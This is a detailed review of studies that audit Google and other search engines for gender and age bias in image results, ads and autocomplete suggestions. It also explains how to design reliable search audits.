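Google shows women as younger than men in most jobs, but US figures suggest that the real workforce is different. Since 2009 there have been no clear differences between the ages of working women and working men. Jobs with more women don't have younger workers either. The correlation between the share of women in a job and the age of its workers was −0.02 in 2012 and −0.05 in 2023, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relationship. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

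Guilbeault and colleagues also compared the pictures with the census. They matched 867 of their categories to census occupations, but the official figures don't give women's and men's ages for each occupation. They instead averaged the ages in the pictures within each of five broad industries and compared these with the median ages for 2019 to 2023. In sales, women were older than men in every one of those years, but Google Images showed the men as older. The same reversal appeared in services and production. In management, the age gap in the pictures was larger than the real gap in every year.

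The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The comparison covers only five industries, so a few occupations with unusual pictures can affect an average, and age bands judged from faces only roughly match median ages in years. It also compares images from websites worldwide with American workers. Some of the people pictured may not be typical workers. A search for "mathematician" may bring up famous mathematicians, who tend to be older than the average mathematician and, historically, were mostly men. That would make the men look older even if nobody held a view about women's ages, although the person searching would see the same page whatever the cause.

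In an article by Dylan Walsh, Solène Delecourt calls the pattern "a culture-wide, statistical distortion of reality". "Distortion" is fair for American jobs, since the pictures differ from the workforce and sometimes show the opposite pattern. "Culture-wide" goes further than the image searches can support. The researchers got similar results from six cities around the world, but all their categories came from an English dictionary, and Magno and colleagues had found that image results depend heavily on language.

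Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist whose handbook on auditing appeared in 2021, said in the Science News article *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* that discrimination against older women at work is well known but has been hard to prove with numbers. The image data don't prove it, because they describe pictures, not hiring or promotion. The paper that reports the image data also includes an experiment on people's beliefs and a test of how ChatGPT writes and scores résumés, which are more directly relevant to discrimination at work.

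### Tiny p-values and weak correlations

Guilbeault and colleagues also report that the age gap is "starkest" for occupations with higher status and earnings, but the correlations behind this claim are very weak. The last column of the table shows each correlation squared, which is the share of the variation it accounts for.

| Feature of the occupation | Correlation with men appearing older | Variation accounted for |
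|---|---|---|
| Status, as rated by 1,002 Americans | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| Prestige, on an official measure | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Median earnings | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Pay gap between men and women | 0.04 | 0.2% |

Knowing an occupation's status therefore tells you almost nothing about whether men will look older than women in its pictures. Yet the p-value for status is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which seems to suggest overwhelming evidence. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance if there were really none. It depends on the amount of data as well as on the strength of the relationship, through the test statistic t:

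t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation and n is the number of observations. A larger t gives a smaller p-value. With r = 0.08 and 100 observations, t is about 0.8, which is not statistically significant. With the same correlation and 20,000 observations, t is about 11 and the p-value is tiny. The paper gives the same p-value for the 5.35-year gap between celebrities, so the p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect.

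The p-value for status also appears to be much too small. The paper gives n as 867 occupations, which would make t about 2.4 and the p-value about 0.02. But the reported t is 11.28, which fits about 20,000 observations, the number of individual ratings (1,002 people each rated 20 occupations). When 27 people rate the same occupation, their ratings are all paired with the same set of pictures, so counting them as 27 independent observations exaggerates the evidence.

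The correlations with earnings and the pay gap have a similar problem, because the analysis counts the same occupations again for each year from 2015 to 2022, while the pictures come from 2020. If each of the roughly 750 occupations counted once, the correlation with earnings would still be statistically significant, but the one with the pay gap would not. The researchers say their results hold after many statistical controls, and a weak correlation can be real. But the finding that women look younger than men is much better supported than the finding that status widens this age gap.

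### Where are the audits of older people?

All this work compares women with men or with other women. No published audit seems to have searched for images of "old people" or "elderly man" and systematically coded how they are portrayed. The existing evidence is anecdotal. Quartz's *The way we portray “old people” is hurting them at work* invites readers to try such a search and describes wrinkled white people in pastel cardigans.

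The closest substitute is *Perceptions in pixels*, which used real searches. The researchers collected 54,070 different image searches from a representative sample of 643 US residents and selected 1,481 that were about people in general rather than a named person. They then examined the top 15 results for each on Google and Bing. In 11 of the 15 most common search categories, the median age of the people pictured was below the US median. More than 30% of the searches were about fashion, where young models are expected, so the result partly reflects what people look for. The study shows that older people are scarce in such results, but not how they are portrayed when they appear.

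The portrayal of older people has been easier to study outside search engines. In *Media Image Landscape*, Thayer and Skufca (2020) analysed pictures from news sites, blogs and social media for AARP, an American organisation that campaigns for people over 50. According to AARP, people over 50 appeared in 15% of the images that contained adults, but made up 46% of American adults. Only 13% of the images of them showed a work setting, compared with 55% of the images of younger people. The researchers chose topics where they expected older people to be over- or under-represented, so these percentages may not hold for online pictures in general.

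When AARP repeated the study with pictures from 2023, the share of negative portrayals had fallen from 28% to 10%, but only 14% of the images showed older people at work. Search engines draw on many of the same kinds of website, so their results may have changed in a similar way. Only an audit could show whether they have, because a search engine could still rank older, more negative pictures first.

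Such an audit would have to look for flattering stereotypes too. In *The marketing of technology products for older people*, Ivan and Loos use the term "visual ageism" for leaving older people out of pictures or misrepresenting them in a prejudiced way. Their earlier research found that the websites of older people's organisations in seven European countries mostly showed healthy, active people. About 30% of the pictures showed frailty in Britain, Poland and Romania, but only 4% did in Finland. An auditor who counted only signs of frailty, such as walking sticks, would find nothing wrong with a page of cheerful 65-year-old cyclists, even if it showed nobody over 80. Researchers have begun to track ageism in AI-generated pictures, as in *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* (Martens, Virgin and colleagues, 2025), and image search could be tested in much the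 same way.

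## What have audits of image and web results found about gender?

The first audits of gender in image search compared pictures of people at work with the real workforce. Later, much larger audits examined who appears when a query names no job, and whether results are more skewed in less equal countries.

### Forty-five occupations

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's pictures of workers with official employment figures. The study started with the 535 occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and kept 96, dropping those that made poor search terms. For example, few people would type "miscellaneous media and communication workers", and a search for "tailor" would miss the women whom people call seamstresses. In late July 2013 the researchers downloaded the top 100 Google images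 for each remaining occupation, and three paid workers labelled the people in every image.

More than half of these occupations were unusable because of their pictures. "Dishwasher" mostly brought up machines, and "baker" brought up people whose surname was Baker. Pictures for "hairdresser" often included a client, so a count of women would have mixed hairdressers with clients. Many pictures for "firefighter" were dark silhouettes in uniform, and the workers often disagreed about them because some labelled the figures male anyway. The share of women varied across the remaining 45 occupations much as it did across the full list, so the filtering probably did not bias the result.

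Women appeared slightly less often in the pictures than in the jobs. When half of an occupation's workers are women, an estimated 45% of the images show women (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). The researchers also tested whether the pictures exaggerated gender imbalances, so that an occupation with 75% men, for example, would have more than 75% men in its pictures. A curve that allowed for exaggeration fitted the data better than one that did not, but the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

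In mostly male occupations, both tendencies reduce the share of women in the pictures. In mostly female occupations, they roughly cancel out, so the share of women in the pictures is close to the real one. The common summary that image search exaggerates gender stereotypes therefore fits the mostly male occupations in this study much better than the mostly female ones.

Counts of women and men also don't measure how they are portrayed. The pictures for "construction worker" included sexualised women who almost certainly did not work in construction, which Kay and colleagues called the "sexy construction worker problem". They paid workers to rate the top pictures of women and men in each occupation on adjectives such as "professional" and "provocative". The raters found pictures of the gender that dominates an occupation slightly more professional, competent and trustworthy, and pictures of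 the other gender slightly more inappropriate. The pictures may have been worse, or the raters may have found a woman in a hard hat less convincing, and the ratings don't show which. If the pictures were worse, adding women to the results for "construction worker" could improve the gender balance while making the page more demeaning.

*An Image of Society* (2021), by Danaé Metaxa and four colleagues, re-examined image results for occupations, this time for race as well as gender. *Representativeness and face-ism* (2022), by Ulloa, Richter and colleagues, reports that the results had not improved in five years.

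### From occupations to neighbours and friends

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) studied social roles such as "neighbour", "friend" and "colleague" as well as occupations. They collected 349,500 images from Google across 3,495 categories, using the same method and category list as in their later study of age. They then examined whether the images were more skewed by gender than written text.

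The researchers measured text with a word embedding, a program that gives each word a position based on the words that tend to appear near it. It learned these positions from more than 100 billion words of Google News articles. A category such as "banker" counted as male-skewed if it was closer to words like "he" and "man" than to words like "she" and "woman". The researchers could measure 2,986 of the categories in both ways.

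Men outnumbered women in the pictures for 62% of these categories, and the news text skewed male for 56%. The researchers also scored each category from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male). The average was 0.14 for the pictures, equivalent to 57% men, and 0.03 for the text.

The researchers describe the male bias as more than four times stronger in images than in text. That ratio exaggerates the difference because the text score it divides by is close to zero. The two scores also measure different things. A score of 0.14 for images comes from counting faces, whereas the text score measures how close words are to each other, and the researchers had to stretch it to run from −1 to 1. They got similar results with other ways of stretching the scale, with several other language models and with news articles from 2021 to 2023. It is therefore reasonable to accept that the images are more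 male-biased than the text, but not to put much weight on the ratio.

Part of the difference comes from the medium rather than the search engine. The sentence "The doctor administered the test" doesn't mention the doctor's gender, but a photograph of the doctor nearly always suggests one. News articles also differ from the web pages Google lists for a query, so the study doesn't show that Google's image results are more skewed than its ordinary web results.

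Guilbeault and colleagues also checked where the pictures came from. Personal blogs were the most common source, followed by business, news and stock photo websites. Much of the skew could therefore exist before Google ranks the pictures, though its ranking still determines which 100 appear first.

### Who appears for "person"?

Official statistics record how many engineers are women, but not how many emotional or competent people are women. In *Competent men and warm women* (2017), Otterbacher, Bates and Clough ran image searches for adjectives describing such traits and looked at which gender appeared in the results for each one. Their method was inspired by a psychological test in which people pick adjectives from a checklist to describe a group.

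Ulloa and colleagues summarise the study as finding that Bing showed too many women for warm traits such as "emotional" and too few for "agentic" traits such as "rational", which concern a person's ability to think and act independently. Feng and Shah (2022) report in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* that the researchers also found what they called a backlash, in which women who went against the stereotype, such as "competent women", were less likely to appear in a positive light. There is no true share of women among rational people to compare with the pictures. But if the share of women rises for "emotional" and falls for "rational" on the same search engine, the adjective is affecting who appears.

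Ulloa and colleagues searched for "person" and for an agentic variant, "intelligent person". In March 2021 they ran 240 automated browsers in Ohio, northern California and London and collected the first 100 images from Google, Bing, China's Baidu and Russia's Yandex. They kept only images with one face. Amazon's image-recognition software labelled each face as female or male, and a research assistant corrected its mistakes.

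The paper reports its results as odds ratios, and these are easy to misread. It interprets Bing's ratio of 0.23 for "person" as meaning that men were four times as likely to appear as women. But for Google's "intelligent person", its chart shows about 30% women, or 0.43 women for every man, while the odds ratio is 0.19, which is 0.43 squared. The analysis apparently counted every image twice, once for whether it showed a woman and once for whether it showed a man. Taking the square root gives the number of women per man, and from that the share of women:

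share of women = √(odds ratio) ÷ (1 + √(odds ratio))

For the query "person" on Bing, this conversion gives 32% women, so men appeared about twice as often as women, not four times. The table shows all eight results converted the same way.

| Search engine | Women among results for "person" | Women among results for "intelligent person" |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 30% |
| Bing | 32% | 28% |
| Yandex | 17% | 24% |
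| Baidu | 68% | 46% |

Google's results for "person" and Baidu's for "intelligent person" did not differ significantly from an even split between women and men. Adding "intelligent" to the query reduced the share of women on Google, Bing and Baidu but raised it on Yandex, where it had been very low.

Ulloa and colleagues interpret the Google figures as a sign that the company made a superficial correction, balancing the results for the obvious query but not for a slightly longer one. That is possible, but an even split on two dates in March 2021 does not show that anyone corrected the results. The two queries may also return different kinds of pictures, since "intelligent person", like "mathematician", may bring up famous people from the past, most of whom were men.

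The Baidu and Yandex results need more caution. All the queries were in English, which most people in China and Russia don't use to search, and Baidu returned only 196 usable images for "intelligent person". For all four search engines, the analysis counts the same picture once for each place, browser and date at which it appeared. About 3,200 distinct pictures produced more than 21,000 observations, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The large gaps, such as those on Yandex, are still convincing.

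### How much of the picture the face fills

Even when women and men appear equally often, photographers may frame them differently. Researchers use the term face-ism for the tendency to show more of a man's face and more of a woman's body. They measure it by dividing the height of the head by the height of the visible body, so a passport photo scores close to 1 and a full-length portrait scores much lower. The framing may matter because, in experiments, people rated someone as more intelligent and ambitious when the face was more prominent.

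Ulloa and colleagues say they were the first to measure how prominently search results show men's and women's faces. On Google, men scored 0.06 higher than women for "person" and 0.20 higher for "intelligent person". The gap was only 0.03 between searches for "man" and "woman", and it disappeared when "intelligent" was added. Bing showed a clearer gap for these gendered searches, at 0.08 without "intelligent" and 0.11 with it. On Yandex, women's faces were more prominent than men's in three of the four comparisons.

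The researchers made 24 comparisons, covering the number of people and the framing. They report that 13 were significantly biased against women, seven showed no significant difference and four were biased against men. However, their tables contain only 12 significant results against women and eight results that were not significant. The extra case is probably Baidu's comparison of "woman" and "man", which they treat as face-ism in their discussion even though its p-value was 0.064.

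The total also hides a difference between the two kinds of bias:

| What the researchers compared | Against women | No significant difference | Against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many women and men appear | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| How prominent their faces are | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Audits have found fairly consistently that search engines showed fewer women. The evidence on faces is mixed and only weakly supports a general claim about face-ism in image search. Counting significant results also gives Google's gap of 0.03 the same weight as its gap of 0.20.

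### "Person" in 52 countries

Ulloa and colleagues searched from only two countries. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) tried to search Google for "person" from 153 countries to test whether the results reflect the surrounding society. They translated the word into each country's main language with Google Translate, and translated it back as a check. Their virtual private network reached 37 countries in August 2021 and 52 in November. In each round, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis counted the women and men in the first 100 results.

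The researchers compared these counts with the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index, which scores countries on women's position in work, education, health and politics. Results in less equal countries showed more men, with a coefficient of 0.47 in August and 0.50 in November. Because the analysis used standardised scales and one predictor, the coefficients equal correlations, and squaring them shows that inequality accounts for about 22% and 25% of the variation. Men made up about 90% of the people pictured in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium.

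The results from the 52 countries are not all independent, because countries that share a language probably get many of the same pictures, as they did in the searches by Magno and colleagues. Ulloa and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between searches from Britain and the United States.

A correlation of 0.50 would be statistically significant with as few as 16 independent countries, so it can withstand a good deal of this overlap. The more serious risk is that a few large language groups produced the correlation. For example, English-speaking countries might happen to be fairly equal and share a balanced page of results, while a group of less equal countries shares another language and a page full of men. The correlation could then reflect two or three words for "person" instead of dozens of societies. Averaging the results by language would test this, as would checking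 whether less equal countries have more men in their results than other countries with the same language.

Translation causes a different problem. Vlasceanu and Amodio chose "person" because many languages have only one form of the word, as with the Spanish "la persona", whereas the word for a doctor often changes with gender. They found no significant difference between languages with gendered nouns and those without. However, a dictionary translation of "person" may be a formal, legal or bureaucratic word, or the title of a film, and each would bring up different pictures. If such quirks occur at random, they make the true relationship look weaker than it is. They could create a false relationship only if words that bring up men were more common in less equal countries, which nobody has shown.

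The measurements also changed a lot in three months. In the 30 countries that the researchers could search both times, the correlation between the August and November results was 0.60, so one round predicts only about 36% of the variation in the other. A single figure, such as Belgium's 30%, is therefore a poor guide to what people in a country usually see.

Together, the two rounds are decent evidence that Google's results for "person" contain more men in less equal countries. They don't establish that inequality causes this, because wealth, the local supply of photographs and the meaning of the search term may all vary with inequality.

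### Pictures of parliaments

Unlike image searches for "person", searches for national parliaments can be checked against public records that give the exact share of women. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, used these records to test whether Google shows a smaller share of women than hold seats. In August 2023 they searched Google Images from 56 countries for the name of each chamber of parliament followed by the local word for "person", as in "senate person". They added "person" to avoid pictures of buildings. The searches covered 84 chambers and produced 6,363 images, in which Amazon's software detected 58,343 people.

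Women made up about 29% of the people in the average image for lower or single chambers and 28% for upper chambers. Both figures are slightly above women's 26.7% share of parliamentary seats worldwide. Chambers with more women members tended to have more women in their pictures, with a correlation of 0.38 for lower chambers and 0.57 for upper ones.

Google's results erred in both directions, which the averages don't show. They included significantly fewer women than held seats in 20 chambers, significantly more in 21, and no clear difference in the other 43, including the US House of Representatives. For the US Senate, the share of women was 5.8 percentage points too low, but the confidence interval ran from 11.6 to 0.07 points too low, so it only just excluded zero. In a set of 84 tests, a few such results will appear by chance.

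In March 2024 the researchers repeated the audit in 11 countries, with 20 automated users for each search, to check that random variation had not caused the result. They collected 152,098 images. Women made up 22.5% of the people shown for lower chambers and 27% for upper ones. When a chamber had ten percentage points more women than another, its images had about five points more, so the images reflected the real differences between parliaments but understated them.

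Google shows far fewer women than men in politics, but on average it does not show fewer women than voters have elected. These results changed the researchers' conclusion. An early version of *Finding the white male* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2024) claimed "compelling evidence" for their assumptions about how search engines represent politicians, but the published version calls the evidence of women's underrepresentation "mixed". The later wording is better because it keeps the two findings separate.

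The software counts everyone it detects, which may include visitors, staff and politicians from decades ago, when parliaments had fewer women. Old photographs would lower the share of women even if Google represented the current members perfectly. A more precise test would identify the people shown and compare them with the list of members.

### Advertisements for brides

Most of this research concerns images, but Urman and Makhortykh (2022), in *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, studied ordinary web results and the advertisements next to them, following Noble's work on searches for "black girls". They combined 242 names of nationalities, regions, ethnic groups and religions with seven words ("people", "women", "men", "females", "males", "girls" and "boys") to make 1,694 queries, from "Afghan boys" to "Norwegian men". They sent them all to Google on nine days in July and August 2020, through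 servers in the United States and Ireland, and saved the first page of results each time.

A query counted as an "ad query" if it brought up at least one advertisement per day on average. Queries about women, females or girls made up 83% of the ad queries in the United States and 88% in Ireland. Over 90% of the advertisements led to dating sites or "mail-order bride" sites, which introduce men in richer countries to women abroad seeking husbands. The query "Ukrainian females" brought up the most advertisements, about seven per page.

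The advertisements were clearly aimed at men. Even a search for "Ukrainian males" brought up one promising "7 Ukrainian Women to Every Man". Popularity alone does not explain which queries attracted advertising, because "Ukrainian females" was usually searched less often than queries chosen at random from those without regular advertising. Queries about religious groups, such as "Muslim women", attracted no advertising.

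The researchers question whether Google should work with these businesses at all, but they suggest a narrower remedy. Google could show the advertisements to people who search for "Ukrainian women to marry" but not on general queries such as "Ukrainian women". Advertisers could then still reach people who want their services, and a student looking for information about Ukraine would not see the advertisements.

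The evidence on the unpaid results is less clear. Urman and Makhortykh trained word embeddings on the text of the results and measured which groups were closest to words about sex, dating and appearance. Most of these words, including "sexy" and "gorgeous", were closer to women, but "erotic", "porn" and "athletic" were closer to men.

The researchers conclude that results sexualise women from poorer regions and Eastern Europe more than other women. The advertisements support this well, but the unpaid results only partly do. In the American data, the terms with the most links to sexualised words were "Peruvian", "Ukrainian" and "Moroccan", but in the Irish data they were "Luxembourger", "Dutch" and "Scandinavian". Each collection of text had fewer than 28,000 different words, which is small for this technique, so a few pages may have greatly affected the results for a rarely mentioned nationality.

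Counting words also doesn't distinguish pages that repeat a stereotype from pages that dispute it. One example of a sexualised result in the paper is an article whose headline promises to dispel a sexual myth about Asian women, although anyone who searches still sees the myth in the headline.

The audit also found that the first page for "Black girls" no longer had the sexualised results that Noble had described. Urman and Makhortykh take this as evidence that Google can correct such results when it wants to, and they argue that it should do the same for other groups at risk of stigma. Fixing queries one at a time would be slow, since their own list contained 1,694.

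### Did Google fix "CEO"?

The best-known correction in image search concerns chief executives. Kay's study received wide press coverage in April 2015. The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) illustrated the research with pictures from that month but took its percentages from searches made in July 2013. According to Feng and Shah, Google responded to the attention by changing the balance of women and men in results for "CEO" and some other occupations. The timing fits this account but doesn't show what Google did or why. Website owners were also publishing more varied pictures. For instance, the photo agency Getty Images had recently started a project with the women's organisation Lean In to improve stock photographs of working women.

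Feng and Shah worked at the same university as two of the researchers behind the original study. In a later article by the University of Washington, Shah explains that the pair "wondered if this CEO image search bias had only been fixed on the surface". They chose ten of the occupations from the 2015 study, including chief executive, nurse, engineer and truck driver. They searched for each one alone and then with "United States" added, and collected up to 200 images per search from Google, Baidu, Yandex and South Korea's Naver, for a total of more than 18,000 images.

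A Google image search for "CEO" showed women and men in about the same proportions as official statistics. When the researchers added "United States", the top images were almost all of men, and when they added "UK", all of them were. Bing's results followed the same pattern. Searches for "CEO" and "chief executive officer" also returned noticeably different shares of women, although the terms mean the same thing. Across the ten occupations, adding the country changed the results most among the first 50 images, which people are most likely to see.

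Feng and Shah conclude that search engines had fixed particular queries without fixing the underlying problem. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that balanced results for one query are little guide to the results for similar queries. It is less certain that someone at Google adjusted the results for "CEO" by hand, because adding a country may change the kind of picture that matches. "CEO" can bring up models in suits from stock photo sites, whereas "CEO United States" probably brings up more news photographs and lists of the people who run the largest American companies, most of whom are men. This would less easily explain the difference between "CEO" and "chief executive officer", though the abbreviation may be more common on some kinds of website than others.

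The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If Google had patched one query, it could extend the patch to others. If the pictures differ because the web pages differ, Google would need a method that works for any query. Feng and Shah proposed one that reorders the results without adding or deleting any. It leaves the first picture in place. At each later position, it compares the share of women so far with a target share and moves up the next picture of whichever gender is underrepresented.

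The researchers tested this on Google's results for the ten occupations, with "United States" added to each search. They scored each page by how far its balance of women and men differed from official employment figures, with zero meaning a perfect match. The score fell for all ten occupations. For chief executives it fell from 0.172 to 0.021, but for primary school teachers it fell only from 0.135 to 0.100. Shuffling the pictures at random worked less well and sometimes made a fairly accurate page worse.

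The method requires knowing the gender of the people in every picture and having a target share of women. Feng and Shah tested five commercial and free programs for detecting gender and found only Amazon's acceptable. It did badly on searches where it could find faces in fewer than half of the images, so they paid people to label those. Official figures can supply the target for chief executives, but someone at the search company would have to choose one for "intelligent person".

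## How is a search audit run so that its results can be trusted?

Vlasceanu and Amodio's results for "person" changed considerably within three months. Google may have changed in the meantime, but the browser, location and exact time of a search also affect what appears. An auditor can't remove all of these influences, but can apply them equally to every group and measure the remaining variation.

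### Choosing and pairing the queries

An audit's list of queries limits what it can find. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), which extends a 2013 conference paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues examined how much Google and Bing tailor results to individual users. They took 110 of their 120 queries from Google's list of the most popular searches of 2011, because popular queries affect many people.

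Using popular searches works less well for stereotypes, since a popular search may not mention any group. Auditors therefore tend to write templates, but some templates bring up insults whatever the group. The programmer gitronald gives the example of "geese are" in *suggests*, a free program for collecting autocomplete suggestions. In May 2019, Google's suggestions for it included "evil", "mean", "aggressive", "jerks" and "the worst". So an audit needs comparison groups and preferably a neutral control, such as the word "people" in Baker and Potts's study.

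Vlasceanu and Amodio checked their translated queries by translating them back into the original language. This catches a wrong meaning but not an unnatural tone. Liu and colleagues found with their two Chinese templates that tone can matter a great deal. It is safer to ask native speakers for several phrasings of each query and run them all.

A search engine may also change the query. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) reports examples from automated searches on up to eight search engines. The Spanish word "protesta" (protest) became "protestant" in some places, a Spanish query about LGBTQ rights lost its last letter, and Baidu garbled the accents in the Portuguese "manifestação". Changes like these can replace the group under study, so auditors need to record both the query they typed and the one the search engine ran.

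The queries in a pair should differ only in the group's name, so an auditor should use the same adjective ("older" or "elderly") and the same singular or plural form for every group.

### How much do identical searches differ?

Two identical searches can return different results for several reasons. Search engines constantly update their index, the stored copy of the web from which they answer queries. They run data centres in many places, and the copies of the index in those centres don't always match. They also run experiments, showing some users different results to see what they click on.

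Hannák and colleagues measured this noise by duplicating one account in every experiment. To test gender, for example, they created one account registered as male, one as "other" and two as female, and had all four send the same queries at the same moment. Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so a difference between the male and female accounts counted as personalisation only if it was larger.

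To compare two lists of results, they used the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap that Magno and colleagues later applied to images:

overlap = number of results on both lists ÷ number of different results on the two lists combined

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. If two lists of ten share nine results, they contain 11 different results between them, so the overlap is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. This measure ignores order, so the researchers also used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of results that the two lists share. It takes the number of pairs in the same order, subtracts the number in the opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. A score of 1 means the shared results are in the same order.

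Two identically configured browsers received almost exactly the same links from Google in a slightly different order, with an average overlap of 0.998 and an order score of 0.88. These figures cover ordinary web results from 2012 and 2013. They are a poor guide to the noise in image results or in today's Google, so an auditor has to measure the noise again for each audit.

Image search can be much noisier. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa, 2021) used 200 automated browsers in Frankfurt, divided between six search engines, to search for pictures of "artificial intelligence" at the same time. Across the 30 browsers that completed the search on Bing, the top ten places held 16 different images. Google's top ten held 11 across its browsers, and Baidu's held exactly ten. The researchers attribute such variation to randomisation, in which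 a search engine deliberately tries out different rankings.

A screenshot of Bing's top ten would have missed at least six of those 16 images. It also would not have shown whether its images appeared to everyone or to one person in 30. The rarer the result an audit should be able to detect, the more times it needs to repeat the search. If a demeaning picture appears in one search in five, and each search is independent, five searches will miss it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and 20 searches will miss it about 1% of the time.

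Makhortykh and colleagues dealt with randomisation by merging the images from all browsers and removing duplicates. The merged set is more complete than any single page, but an image that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared 30 times. An auditor who wants to know what people usually see should also record how often each image appeared.

### Browsers, places and times

Auditors usually start with a clean browser, so that earlier searches don't influence the results. A script deletes the browser's history, cookies (small files that websites use to recognise a returning visitor) and other stored data, and does this again after each query. The search engine then treats the browser as a new visitor and shows a cookie consent notice every time. These notices differ between regions, and a script that can't handle one may save the notice instead of the results.

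Hannák and colleagues found that a user's account details and history affected Google results less than they expected. A logged-in user got the same links as one without cookies, though about two of them appeared in different positions. The gender and age on an account made no measurable difference. For 30 days, they also had accounts search, click and browse like members of particular groups, such as people over 65 or people earning more than $150,000, and found no effect. Search engines may have changed since, but this result suggests that creating elaborate false identities is not always worth the effort.

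Real users still see different pages. When Hannák and colleagues compared 200 recruited Google users with fresh accounts, they attributed differences in 11.7% of results to personalisation, mostly by location. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) compared people who had entered the same election-related query on the same day. Their average overlap was 0.58, or about six shared results out of eight. The study counted results from the same website as identical, so the overlap between exact pages was probably lower. The figure reflects noise and differences in place and time as well as personalisation, and Hannák and colleagues had found political queries to be the most personalised kind. A clean browser therefore shows what a new visitor would see, and many users are not new visitors, but this finding doesn't show that a clean browser gives misleading comparisons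 between groups.

Location had the clearest effect. Between US states, the average overlap score was 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing. Replacing one of ten results lowers the score to 0.82, so the Google figure amounts to roughly one replaced result on every second page. Differences are larger between countries, which stereotype audits often compare. To search from the place they want to study, auditors can rent a server there or use a virtual private network.

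A search engine may assign a server the wrong location. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines from an Amazon data centre in Virginia, and nine of them received results for the United Kingdom, probably because Google had the wrong location for their IP addresses. An auditor who hadn't looked at the pages would have recorded British results as American ones. A simple check before the audit is to search for something with an obvious local answer, such as the name of a chain of shops.

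Hannák and colleagues ran the searches for every account at the same time. They also directed all their machines to a single Google address so that the searches would not reach different data centres.

Running queries too close together can also cause errors. When the researchers searched for "hawaii" in Boston and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters", Google included the shop's branches in Hawaii. In one test, only about seven of a query's ten results matched those from a browser that had made no earlier search. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between queries. They found no such effect on Bing or DuckDuckGo. In a stereotype audit, searching for "criminals" just before "immigrants" could create the association that the auditor is looking for.

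### How deep to look and what to save

Few people scroll far, so the first ten results matter most, but ten pictures are too few to estimate the share of women with any precision. Ulloa and colleagues aimed to collect 50 results each for text, news, images and videos. Collecting more results takes more requests and adds noise, since lower-ranked results differed more between users in the study by Hannák and colleagues. One solution is to report the top ten separately, as Makhortykh and colleagues did when they divided the first 30 images into three sets of ten.

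Sending the same query several times at once measures noise, while repeating an audit over several days also captures real change. From one day to the next, the average overlap on Google was about 0.9, but the order score was only 0.5. Claims about who appears on the first page are therefore likely to last longer than claims about who comes first. Political queries changed fastest and factual ones slowest. For the 2020 US election, one of the audits by Ulloa and colleagues ran three queries 330 times over more than four days.

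Ulloa and colleagues recommend saving the full page code the browser received, instead of extracting only the links or names of interest. Search engines redesign their pages without notice, and a script written for the old layout may record nothing. With the full page, an auditor can correct the script and extract the results again, or extract details that didn't seem important at first, such as advertisements. Auditors need to save images separately because the page contains only links to them. Makhortykh and colleagues had to leave out images that websites had since removed.

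### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Google's suggestions differ between women, men, old people and young people. She writes ten templates, such as "why are [group] so", and runs each query from three cities, where five clean browsers send it at the same moment. That makes 10 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 600 requests. With 60 browsers, she can run all four groups together and finish in ten rounds. If the rounds are 11 minutes apart, this takes less than two hours. A single browser with the same pauses would need more than four and a half days and could not send the repeats simultaneously.

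Before comparing the lists, she removes the group's name from each suggestion. Otherwise "why are women so tired" and "why are men so tired" would count as different, and no two groups' lists could overlap.

Suppose every list contains ten suggestions. Two identical queries share nine of them on average, so their lists contain 11 different suggestions and the overlap is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. The matched queries for women and men share three, so their lists contain 17 different suggestions and the overlap is 3 ÷ 17, or 0.18. Changing the group replaces seven suggestions in ten, compared with one from noise alone. If this pattern holds across templates, the group's name affects what Google suggests.

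The 600 requests are weaker evidence than they seem because they use only ten query templates. Adding browsers makes the figure for each template more precise but doesn't show whether the result holds for other templates. A cautious test is to calculate one pair of averages per template and count how often the overlap between groups is lower than the overlap between identical queries. If the group's name had no effect, the overlap between groups would be about as likely to be higher as lower for each template, and the chance of it being lower for all ten would be about 1 in 1,000 (½¹⁰).

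A low overlap doesn't show that the suggestions are stereotypes, because the seven that differ might be about pregnancy and beards. The measure exaggerates the gap by treating "tired" and "exhausted" as completely different. Conversely, two groups could share nine of ten suggestions while the tenth is a slur against one of the groups. Somebody still has to read and label the suggestions and decide which differences would be expected anyway.

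Auditors also can't tell from the overlap figure why two lists differ, since people's past searches and Google's moderation could both be responsible. They need to treat blank lists separately. If Google offers ten suggestions for one group and none for the other, the overlap is zero, the same as for two full lists with nothing in common. If both lists are blank, the overlap is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

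### What breaks in a large audit

Ulloa and colleagues collected data in 15 rounds between February 2020 and May 2021, using 20 to 720 automated browsers in each. Their program opened a search engine, accepted the cookie notice and waited for the start of the next minute. It then typed the query, clicked the search button, and scrolled and clicked through the text, news, image and video results. Each run was meant to take less than four minutes, but a new run started only every seven minutes so that slow browsers could catch up.

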